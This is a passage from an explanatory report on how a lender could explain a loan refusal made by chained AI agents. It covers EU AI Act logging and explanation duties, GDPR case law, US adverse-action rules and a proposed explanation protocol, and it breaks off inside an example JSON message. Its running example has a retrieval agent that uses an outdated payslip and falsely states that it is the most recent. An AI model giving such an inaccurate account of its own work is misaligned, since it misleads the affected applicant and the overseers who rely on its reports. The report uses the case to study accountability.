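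| 73 | Provider | Reporting and investigating serious incidents | Explanation of the cause |

Six months is the minimum for keeping logs. The period must suit the system's purpose, and data protection law or other rules can change it. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. If the applicant complains after eight months, the lender may still have a full description of its retrieval agent but no log of the search that found her payslips.

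Article 13 comes closest to requiring explanations in ordinary use. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That qualifier seems to allow systems without this ability, although deployers must still be able to interpret the output. For the loan system, a useful instruction would be "The retrieval agent returns one document and does not report conflicting ones." This wouldn't explain any particular refusal, but an employee who read it would know to open the file.

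Under Article 14, supervisors must be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The experiments on supervision suggest that this is hard. A display showing both payslips would help, but the Act leaves the choice of display to the provider and deployer. The Act requires a second person to check a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

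Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The lender controls the applicant's file, so a regulator could argue that an outdated payslip is not relevant data. The lender could reply that the duty concerns the kind of data it uses and that payslips are relevant to a loan.

Article 73 is the only one of the seven that expressly concerns causes. It applies to serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One refusal based on an old payslip probably wouldn't qualify. Refusals might qualify if the retrieval agent chose outdated payslips more often for women returning from parental leave, and the lender discriminated against them as a result.

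The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In most cases, the deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The article doesn't require anyone to name the agent or step responsible. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but until it tells the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer who wants to test whether the order of the payslips mattered should therefore experiment on a copy of the retrieval agent.

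### How little Article 12 fixes

Under Article 12, logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article doesn't specify which events in a loan application serve these purposes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for loans. Such a list might include the income figure, its source, any conflicting documents, the cutoff, and the employee who approved the refusal. The lender's six-entry log would probably satisfy Article 12, and a log that left out the search results might too.

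*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. The paper proposes also recording who had authority at each point, when someone exercised oversight, how errors were repaired, and who made the final decision.

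Unlike the six entries, such a log would show whether an employee had reviewed the refusal or the decision agent had sent it alone. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot. Regulators may not accept the paper's reading of Article 12, since the article mentions none of the proposed log items.

### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Guides that give 2 August 2026 for these rules are out of date, though that is still the Act's general date of application.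 The online copy of *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates.

The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains every article in the table except Article 73. The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 has therefore applied since August 2026. It probably doesn't bind the lender yet, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

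A private lender that launched its loan system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could therefore avoid all seven duties indefinitely. But a system built on language models may not stay exempt for long, because replacing the model behind the retrieval agent could change how it chooses documents. Article 111 doesn't settle whether that is a significant change, though a regulator might well treat it as one.

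### Standards that could fill the gaps

Technical standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

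The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN submitted the draft for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules begin to apply to credit scoring. The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common logging requirements and a model for the information to record. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished.

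The European draft interprets traceability under Article 12 narrowly. An authority or provider should be able to check from the logs whether the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The run that led to the refused loan would probably pass this check, because the retrieval agent was supposed to find proof of income and returned a genuine payslip.

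In other respects, the draft could require more than the Act itself. Providers must decide which events to log based on the hazards they identify. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, they must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Under the draft, an event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen. If the lender had identified outdated documents as a hazard, its system might have to record that nobody had checked a payslip's date. The standard would help much less if the lender had overlooked that hazard.

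VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the draft also covers events that help deployers monitor a system, and what the instructions for use should contain. Like the Act, the draft has special provisions for remote biometric identification. Separate drafts cover the more explanatory duties. Part 2 of the series, described in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets requirements for transparency, and Part 3 covers human oversight. German public comment on Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

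Outsiders have limited ways to follow this work. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least 105.20 euros for the draft on oversight. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

### A chain of suppliers

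Suppose the lender runs the decision agent itself, on a model it rents from an AI company. It buys the retrieval agent from a software vendor and scores from a scoring firm, and both suppliers run their products on their own servers. The lender is the provider of the combined system, but Articles 19 and 26 require it to keep logs only if they are under its control.

The scoring firm's product exists to produce credit scores, so the firm is probably the provider of a high-risk system and would have to keep logs too. It might be exempt if the tool is a simple formula that someone wrote by hand, which may not count as an AI system. The retrieval vendor's agent made the mistake, but if the vendor sells it as a general document-search agent, the product isn't high-risk on its own, and Articles 12 and 19 of the Act don't require the vendor to log anything.

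The Act addresses this problem mainly through Article 25(4), which requires the lender and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the lender needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this duty. But the article doesn't explicitly require suppliers to hand over logs, and it doesn't specify how long they must keep them or how to match them with the lender's. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

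The duty to make an agreement doesn't cover free and open-source tools unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the retrieval agent were an exempt tool, the lender would have to arrange the logging itself. Agents that choose their own tools during a run are also a problem, because the lender can't have a written agreement with a supplier it doesn't yet know about. To comply, it would probably have to limit its agents to a list of approved suppliers.

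*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. It argues that the law already contains many relevant duties, but attaches them to roles that don't match how agents divide up their work. A supervisor may see only the final output, while another company has the log of the step that mattered. It recommends that companies set out what each party controls, what evidence each must provide, and when a duty passes from one party to another. This is expert opinion and not a tested method, but it describes the lender's problem well.

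Jenkins and colleagues also warn that records kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. They suggest giving each party access only to the records it needs to answer the questions it is entitled to ask. A regulator investigating the refusal would need both payslips, for example, but the scoring firm would need only the income figure.

### What a supervisor could reconstruct

Financial supervisors normally enforce the AI Act for the lenders they regulate. If a supervisor makes a reasoned request, the provider of an AI system must give it access to the logs the provider controls. The supervisor can also obtain the system's documentation and the data used to develop the system. The supervisor can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

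Once the duties apply, these are the records that could explain the refusal:

| Record | Who has it | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision agent's log | Lender, which must keep it | That 1,900 came from the retrieval agent and the score was 540 |
| The decision agent's instructions | Lender | That the cutoff was 600 |
| The applicant's file | Lender | That payslip B existed and showed 3,200 |
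| The scoring log | Scoring firm, which must keep it if its tool is a high-risk AI system | That 540 was the correct score for 1,900 |
| The search results and the retrieval agent's reasoning | Retrieval vendor, if the contract requires it | That the agent saw both payslips, and what it wrote about them |
| The exact model version and settings | AI company and retrieval vendor, if their contracts require it | Whether anyone can replay the run under the original conditions |

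Even without the vendor's records, the supervisor could discover most of what happened. It could compare the 1,900 with the two payslips, ask for a new score based on 3,200, and find that the lender would have approved the loan. It could also look for other affected applicants by taking files with more than one payslip and comparing the payslips with the income the lender used. None of this requires knowing why the retrieval agent prefers old documents.

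The supervisor would need that reason to judge whether a repair would work. Finding it would take replays with the same version of the agent, which might be impossible if the vendor had since replaced the model.

The lender also has to be careful about how it presents the agent's account, because a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover. The lender would be making a false statement if it repeated the retrieval agent's claim that payslip A was the most recent, but it could truthfully say that the agent wrote this and that the file contradicts it.

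### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do and which tools and data they can access, and to define points at which a person must approve an action. It also recommends technical controls throughout an agent's life cycle, and transparency and training for users.

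This advice fits the loan system more closely than Article 12 does, because it deals directly with tools and permissions, but the framework is voluntary.

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk, which is the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. It called on banks to have models validated independently and to document them well enough for an unfamiliar reader to understand how they work. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with revised guidance that does not cover generative or agentic AI.

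At an American bank with the same loan system, the new guidance would therefore apply to a conventional scoring model but not to the two agents. Supervisors could still examine the agents under their general powers over how banks manage risk. A validator who tested only the scoring model would find no fault in it and have no reason to open the payslips. A validator might also have missed the mistake under the old guidance, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and choosing between two documents doesn't clearly fit that definition.

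## What reasons are owed to a person affected by a decision?

A supervisor can demand the lender's records, but the applicant may have only a refusal letter. In the EU, the GDPR lets her ask for an explanation if the decision was fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made with the help of a high-risk system. American credit law entitles her to the lender's main reasons for refusing her, whether or not a computer was involved.

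### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

There are three exceptions. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

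Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the loan applicant a right to information about the decision. If she asks, the lender must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The lender has this duty because it is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use her data.

The decision agent refused the loan two seconds after the score arrived, and no employee reviewed the refusal, so these rules apply. They might not have applied if an employee had signed the letter. However, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which suggests that a signature alone isn't enough to avoid the rules. Rijo also links Article 22 to an 825 million euro fine on Uber.

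In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself count as an automated decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract. If the lender's employees nearly always follow an outside firm's score, the applicant could ask that firm for an explanation too. But the firm could only tell her how an income of 1,900 euros produced a score of 540, because it never saw the payslips.

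### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, is the leading judgment on what a firm must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had given her a score indicating very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

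Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had provided nothing more. CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
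- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in the preamble. The court found the right in Article 15(1)(h). Its main argument was that people can't effectively contest a decision, or even comment on it, without understanding the reasons for it.

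The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A firm can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The lender therefore couldn't satisfy the applicant's request by sending her its scoring formula or the full trace, though either might be useful to an expert.

The words "actually applied" require an agent's explanation to be faithful as well as clear. The retrieval agent's line "Payslip A is the most recent" is clear, but it would fail this test because it is false.

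### What would have changed the result

For credit profiles, the court suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation, in which the firm tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender can work this out by running the scoring tool with different incomes.

The wording of such an answer makes a large difference. Here are two ways to describe the same calculation:

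- "We would have approved the loan with a monthly income of about 2,770 euros."
- "We would have approved the loan if your monthly income had been about 870 euros higher."

Both sentences correctly describe the scoring tool. The applicant earns 3,200 euros, so she would see immediately from the first sentence that something had gone wrong. The second would lead her to think that she needed about 4,070 euros.

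The judgment also distinguishes explaining the logic from checking the data. The right to verify that personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their data, and not from point (h). The applicant would benefit from asking for both. A copy of her data should include the 1,900 euro figure and both payslips, and she can then use Article 16 to have the figure corrected.

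It is less clear whether the lender must also explain why the retrieval agent chose payslip A. Choosing a document is arguably part of the procedure the lender applied to the applicant's data. But the lender may not know the reason, and finding it could take many replays. The court's judgment concerned a scoring method that Dun & Bradstreet understood and wanted to keep secret, so it doesn't settle how much a firm must investigate a system it doesn't understand. To contest this refusal, the applicant only needs to know which payslip the lender used.

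### When a firm claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

The firm may not do this weighing itself. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises this procedure. The GDPR's preamble adds that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

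This treatment would suit the list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted. An authority could use the list to check whether Dun & Bradstreet had described its method correctly, without showing CK anyone else's credit record.

The lender has much less to protect in the loan case, since the payslips and the income figure are the applicant's own data. The threshold of 2,770 euros reveals a little about the scoring. If the letter also gave her score of 540 and the cutoff of 600, she could divide the 60 points she lacked by the 870 euros she lacked and get the tool's weight for income, 0.069 points per euro. A lender that considers this weight valuable could give her the two income figures and leave out the scores.

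### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The new Article 22 would have listed the conditions under which firms may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then have justified automated refusals more easily, but applicants would have kept the right to information in Article 15(1)(h).

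The EU's member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, reviewed an early compromise text among the member states in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and found that the changes appeared to have been removed.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, after which negotiations can begin. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final law, the existing Article 22 still applies, and negotiators could still bring back some of the Commission's changes.

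### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for an explanation. In the loan example, she would ask the lender, even if it had bought the whole system from another company. Three conditions apply:

- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Credit scoring is on that list. The article excludes one category, critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.
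- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition depends on what she believes, so she probably doesn't have to prove the harm before she asks. A refusal based on the wrong income could affect her right to data protection, which the EU treats as a fundamental right.

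Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It would therefore cover a refusal by an employee who had read the AI system's score, thought about it and agreed. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly fills the gap the GDPR leaves when a human takes a real part in the decision.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements" of the decision. The article doesn't define either, and both are harder to determine when several agents took part.

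The system's role depends on what one counts as part of it. If the lender counts only the scoring tool as the high-risk system, it could truthfully answer, "An AI system calculated your credit score," but this would leave out the agent that made the mistake. If it counts the two agents and the tool as one system, a fair answer would be, "The system chose a payslip from your file, calculated a score from it and refused the loan. No employee reviewed the refusal."

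The second answer is much better, and the purpose of the article supports it. The agents and the tool worked together on one assessment of creditworthiness, and an applicant can't understand the system's role if she hears about only one part of it. But the lender shouldn't list every handover, since that would be a trace, not a clear explanation. A reasonable test is to mention a step if a different result there would have changed the decision. By this test, the lender should mention the choice of payslip but not the opening of the session.

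Under either reading, the main elements should include the income figure, because the article refers to the elements of the decision, not just those of the AI system's output. The lender would also have to mention the minimum score, at least in general terms, since the refusal can't be understood without it. If an employee took part in the decision, the main elements would include whatever the employee added, such as a concern about the applicant's debts.

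### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Mahale reads Article 86 as applying from 2 August 2026, but the logging duties that could supply evidence for an explanation do not apply until 2 December 2027. During the 16 months between, a person could demand an explanation from a lender that had no duty under the Act to keep the records needed to check it.

The amended Article 113, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, supports this reading. It sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with some exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and no exception covers Article 86, which comes later in the Act under the heading "Remedies". The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the 2026 amendment left the general date unchanged.

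The opposing view is that Article 86 can have no practical effect until the high-risk rules begin. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the provisions on high-risk systems as pushed back to December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the date depends on how Article 6 classifies a system. Article 6 is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so one could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to.

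This argument isn't conclusive, because Article 86 refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 113 doesn't postpone that annex. A court could look at the list and find credit scoring there.

Article 111 is a better reason to doubt that the applicant could use the right today. It exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers everything in "this Regulation" except the Act's outright prohibitions, not just the postponed duties.

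Any credit system that refuses someone before 2 December 2027 is necessarily in service before that date, and no change made before then can end its exemption. So Article 86 appears to bind no private lender before then, though Mahale seems to be right about when it formally began to apply.

A court might read Article 111 more narrowly, although the words "this Regulation" make that reading hard to accept. The article's cutoff is the date the Chapter III duties begin, so one could argue that it was meant to delay only those duties.

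The dispute matters less for the applicant in the loan example than for many others, because the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation of a fully automated refusal. It matters most to someone refused by an employee who used an AI system's output but made a real decision. That person also might not know there was an AI system to ask about, because the deployer's duty to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them is in Article 26, one of the postponed articles.

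### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is mainly a law against discrimination. It requires lenders to give reasons partly because having to state them makes it harder to hide a forbidden one. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, its notice, known as an adverse-action notice, must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

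The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rejects a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score or that the decision followed the lender's internal policies. "Your score was 540 and our cutoff is 600" would therefore be insufficient, even if accurate.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that used a scoring system must give the real reasons even when their connection to creditworthiness isn't obvious. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

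The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender can't use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's complexity is no defence. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample form when that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender refuses someone because its model counted her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

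The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The statute and Regulation B themselves require specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models. Without the circulars, a lender would still have to give accurate reasons but would have less guidance on how precise they must be.

### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

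| Place | What the person must be able to learn | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | On request, the logic of the system, what it produced about her, and how the business used that result | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such systems |
| Colorado, under its 2024 law | The principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data | Postponed from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for a rewrite |
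| United Kingdom | Information about significant decisions made about her without meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |

The rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important decisions, including lending. They probably wouldn't help the applicant much, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, and that data includes most of a loan file. The rules will matter more to people whom an automated system turns down for a job, for example.

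Colorado's 2024 law would have suited the loan case unusually well, because it required businesses to disclose the source of the data and give people a chance to correct it. A proper notice would have led the applicant to the payslip. Legislators postponed the law to revise it, so these duties may not apply in their original form.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Firms now have more freedom to make automated decisions, except with sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. People in the UK also keep their right to information about the logic behind these decisions. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting that right, but they don't have to follow the judgment because it came after the UK left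 the EU.

### Writing the letter

The quickest letter the lender could send the applicant is one sentence: "We refused your application because the income on file is too low."

The sentence is true of the 1,900 euros the lender used, and in the United States it might well be enough. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is one of the standard reasons on Regulation B's sample form, income was the factor the tool scored, and the lender doesn't have to explain how income counted against her. The CFPB's 2023 warning may not help her either, since it was about reasons that name the wrong factor.

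In the EU, the sentence is harder to defend. It names a type of data that the lender used, but it doesn't describe the procedure or what would have led to approval. It also omits the system's role, which an explanation under Article 86 must cover.

In both places, the sentence hides the error. The applicant would assume that "the income on file" means the 3,200 euros she earns and that the lender requires more. She might apply for a smaller loan or give up, when she only needs to point to the current payslip.

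A letter that meets the EU's requirements and also helps her could read:

> We have refused your loan application. An automated system made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. The system took a monthly income of 1,900 euros from a payslip in your file, used it to calculate a credit score, and compared the score with our minimum. Your file also contains a payslip for 3,200 euros, which the system did not use. With all other details unchanged, we would have approved the loan with a monthly income of about 2,770 euros. If the income we used is wrong, please tell us. You can ask for a copy of your data, give your view, contest the decision and have an employee review it.

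An American lender, with the same figures in dollars, could keep the standard reason and add two sentences:

> We refused your application mainly because your income was too low for the amount of credit you requested. We used a monthly income of $1,900, taken from a payslip in your file. Your file also contains a payslip for $3,200, which we did not use.

The full notice would also need the lender's name and address, a statement about the ban on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. Regulation B doesn't require the last two sentences of the reason, but they are the ones that would let her correct the mistake.

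Neither letter explains why the retrieval agent chose the older payslip, and neither needs to. The lender can find the two income figures in its log and in the applicant's file, and it can calculate the threshold with the scoring tool. A lender that had to put both figures in the letter might also notice that they conflict, and could then check the income instead of refusing the loan.

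## What would an explanation protocol have to provide?

An employee could write either of those letters from the log and the applicant's file. The applicant's agent needs an explanation protocol to get the same information from the lender's agent or any other firm's agent. An explanation protocol is a set of messages, agreed on by both sides, for asking about a decision, answering, and disputing the answer. Existing protocols contain parts of one.

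### Ten requirements

Each decision needs a stable identifier. The applicant may complain a week after the refusal, and a supervisor may have to match the lender's log with those of the retrieval vendor and the scoring firm. The identifier must cover the whole decision, because the document search, the score and the letter each have their own records.

An explanation protocol has to distinguish types of question, at least "why", "why not" and "what if", because each is answered differently. The lender's software can answer "Why did you refuse?" from its records. "Why did you not approve?" specifies an alternative outcome (a foil), which narrows the answer. Answering "What if the income had been 3,200 euros?" requires running the software again with that income. If all three arrive as free text, a language model has to guess which type the sender meant.

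A claim about a payslip should link to that payslip so the receiver can check the claim. The link should include a hash of the document, which would show whether the lender had replaced the file after the decision.

Each claim should also be labelled as a recorded fact, which is in the log; a tested cause, which somebody checked by changing a step and running the system again; or a self-report, which rests only on what a model wrote. Without labels, "The income came from payslip A" and "Payslip A is the most recent" look equally reliable to the applicant's agent. Ordinary software should assign the labels, since a model that can invent a reason can also mislabel it. The software would accept a claim as recorded only if it matched a log entry, and as tested only if a test result came with it. A recorded fact can still be wrong about the world, as the figure of 1,900 euros was.

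If somebody has checked a claim, the answer should include who ran the check, what they changed, how many runs they made, and what happened in runs without the change. A regulator could do little with the word "verified" alone.

An explanation protocol has to pass on reasons along with delegated work. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture for auditing agents links a user's intent to each delegation, authorization and action, so an investigator can follow a request down the chain. Explanations also have to come back up the chain. If the retrieval agent had replied "1,900 euros from payslip A, payslip B not used", the decision agent could have passed this on when the applicant's agent asked. Without such a reply, the decision agent needs a way to forward the question to the retrieval agent.

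Different audiences need different versions of the same answer. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an Internet-Draft that expired in April 2026, calls for messages to carry tags that show whether the content is for a user or for another agent. It also suggests that a receiving agent state what background information it is prepared to process. For the loan, the applicant might get two sentences and her agent a list of claims. The sentences should draw only on those claims, or the lender could give the two of them conflicting explanations.

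The applicant's agent must be able to follow up and to dispute one claim at a time. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) applies a protocol from Baskar and colleagues to conversations between people and language models. Each reply in that protocol covers the whole explanation, but the applicant's agent would want to accept the lender's arithmetic and dispute only the income figure.

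The lender's agent may refuse to answer, but it should give a reason, such as "we don't know", "we no longer have the record" or "this is a trade secret". The applicant's options depend on the reason. She could ask a data protection authority to look at a trade secret, but the authority couldn't help her with a record that no longer exists.

Finally, the records have to be kept for as long as somebody may ask about the decision. Sharif recommends keeping a high-risk system's audit trail for at least 12 months, twice the EU AI Act's minimum. That would cover an applicant who complains after eight months. The lender should also keep the explanations it gives, so that a supervisor can compare them with what the lender says later.

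### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a format for the content of an explanation, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has three parts:

- The artifact is the explanation that a person reads, such as a ranking of features or a summary of tool calls.
- The linked evidence is the material behind it, such as the input, retrieved documents, tool calls and snapshots of the agent's state.
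- The verification signals indicate how far a reader can rely on the artifact.

One of their examples is a model that sorts job advertisements into IT jobs and others. The artifact is a set of SHAP values for the words in an advertisement. The evidence is the text, the predicted category and the model's confidence. The verification signal is how stable the ranking of the words is when the text changes slightly, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. In the researchers' test, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 for a simple linear classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean an identical order.

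For an agent that books flights, the artifact is a trace that links the agent's reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the user's request, the arguments and results of each tool call, and any changes to the agent's plan or memory. The verification signals are the faults that a judging model marks in the run, and replays that check whether the run comes out the same way. Chaduvula and colleagues also want the packet to show where the agent said one thing and did another.

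All of these signals could look good for the refused loan. The retrieval agent wrote that it would use payslip A, and it did. A judging model might find nothing wrong with the tool calls. An unaltered replay with the same random numbers should end in the same refusal. To explain the refusal, the packet would need a replay with payslip B, which its definition permits but doesn't require.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares four authors with Chaduvula's paper, expands the packet into a six-part record for auditors.

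| Part of the survey's packet | For the refused loan |
| --- | --- |
| Summary of the plan, with rejected alternatives | Get proof of income, get a score, apply the cutoff |
| References to evidence | Identifiers and hashes of the documents retrieved |
| Tool traces | The scoring call, with 1,900 going in and 540 coming out |
| Policy and fairness differences | Any safety rule that the run triggered, and gaps between groups of applicants |
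| Signatures and timestamps | The lender's signature and the time of the refusal |
| Resource use | Energy, carbon emissions and computing steps |

Payslip B would appear in the first row only if the system treated it as a rejected alternative. In the survey's sample packet, the rejected item is a search tool that the agent chose not to use.

Raza and colleagues also describe a gate that each decision must pass before release. Software verifies the signatures and hashes, then checks that the agent's actions match its plan closely enough and that the gap between groups is small enough. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and reverses the decision. The refusal would probably pass, because the agents followed their plan and a gap between groups shows up only over many decisions.

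The survey's version is better for audits because a signed packet with hashes is harder to alter afterwards. But one signature covers both the tool traces, which software recorded, and the plan summary, which a model may have written, so a reader could easily take them to be equally reliable. The survey reports no trial of the packet with real systems or users and leaves that to later work.

Neither version includes a question about the decision. The "question" field in the survey's sample holds the question the agent was working on. The system assembles a packet for every decision before anyone has asked about it, so the packet has no foil and no place for a reply. Raza and colleagues want users to be able to ask questions and appeal, but they treat this as a separate mechanism and don't define messages for it. A packet is closer to a very good record than to an explanation, although it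 would supply much of what an explanation needs.

### An exchange about the refused loan

The following exchange is an illustration. The messages are invented, and no existing protocol defines them. The applicant's agent begins with a contrastive question.

```
{ "message": 1,
  "type": "why-not",
  "decision": "refusal-7314",
  "outcome": "refused",
  "expected": "approved" }
```

The lender's agent answers with three claims and withholds the evidence for one of them.

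```
{ "message": 2,
  "type": "answer",
  "about": "message 1",
  "claims": [
    { "id": "a",
      "claim": "The income used was 1,900 euros, from payslip A",
      "label": "recorded fact",
      "evidence": "log entries 4 and 5" },
    { "id": "b",
      "claim": "The score was below the minimum",
      "label": "recorded fact",
      "evidence": "withheld",
      "ground": "trade secret",
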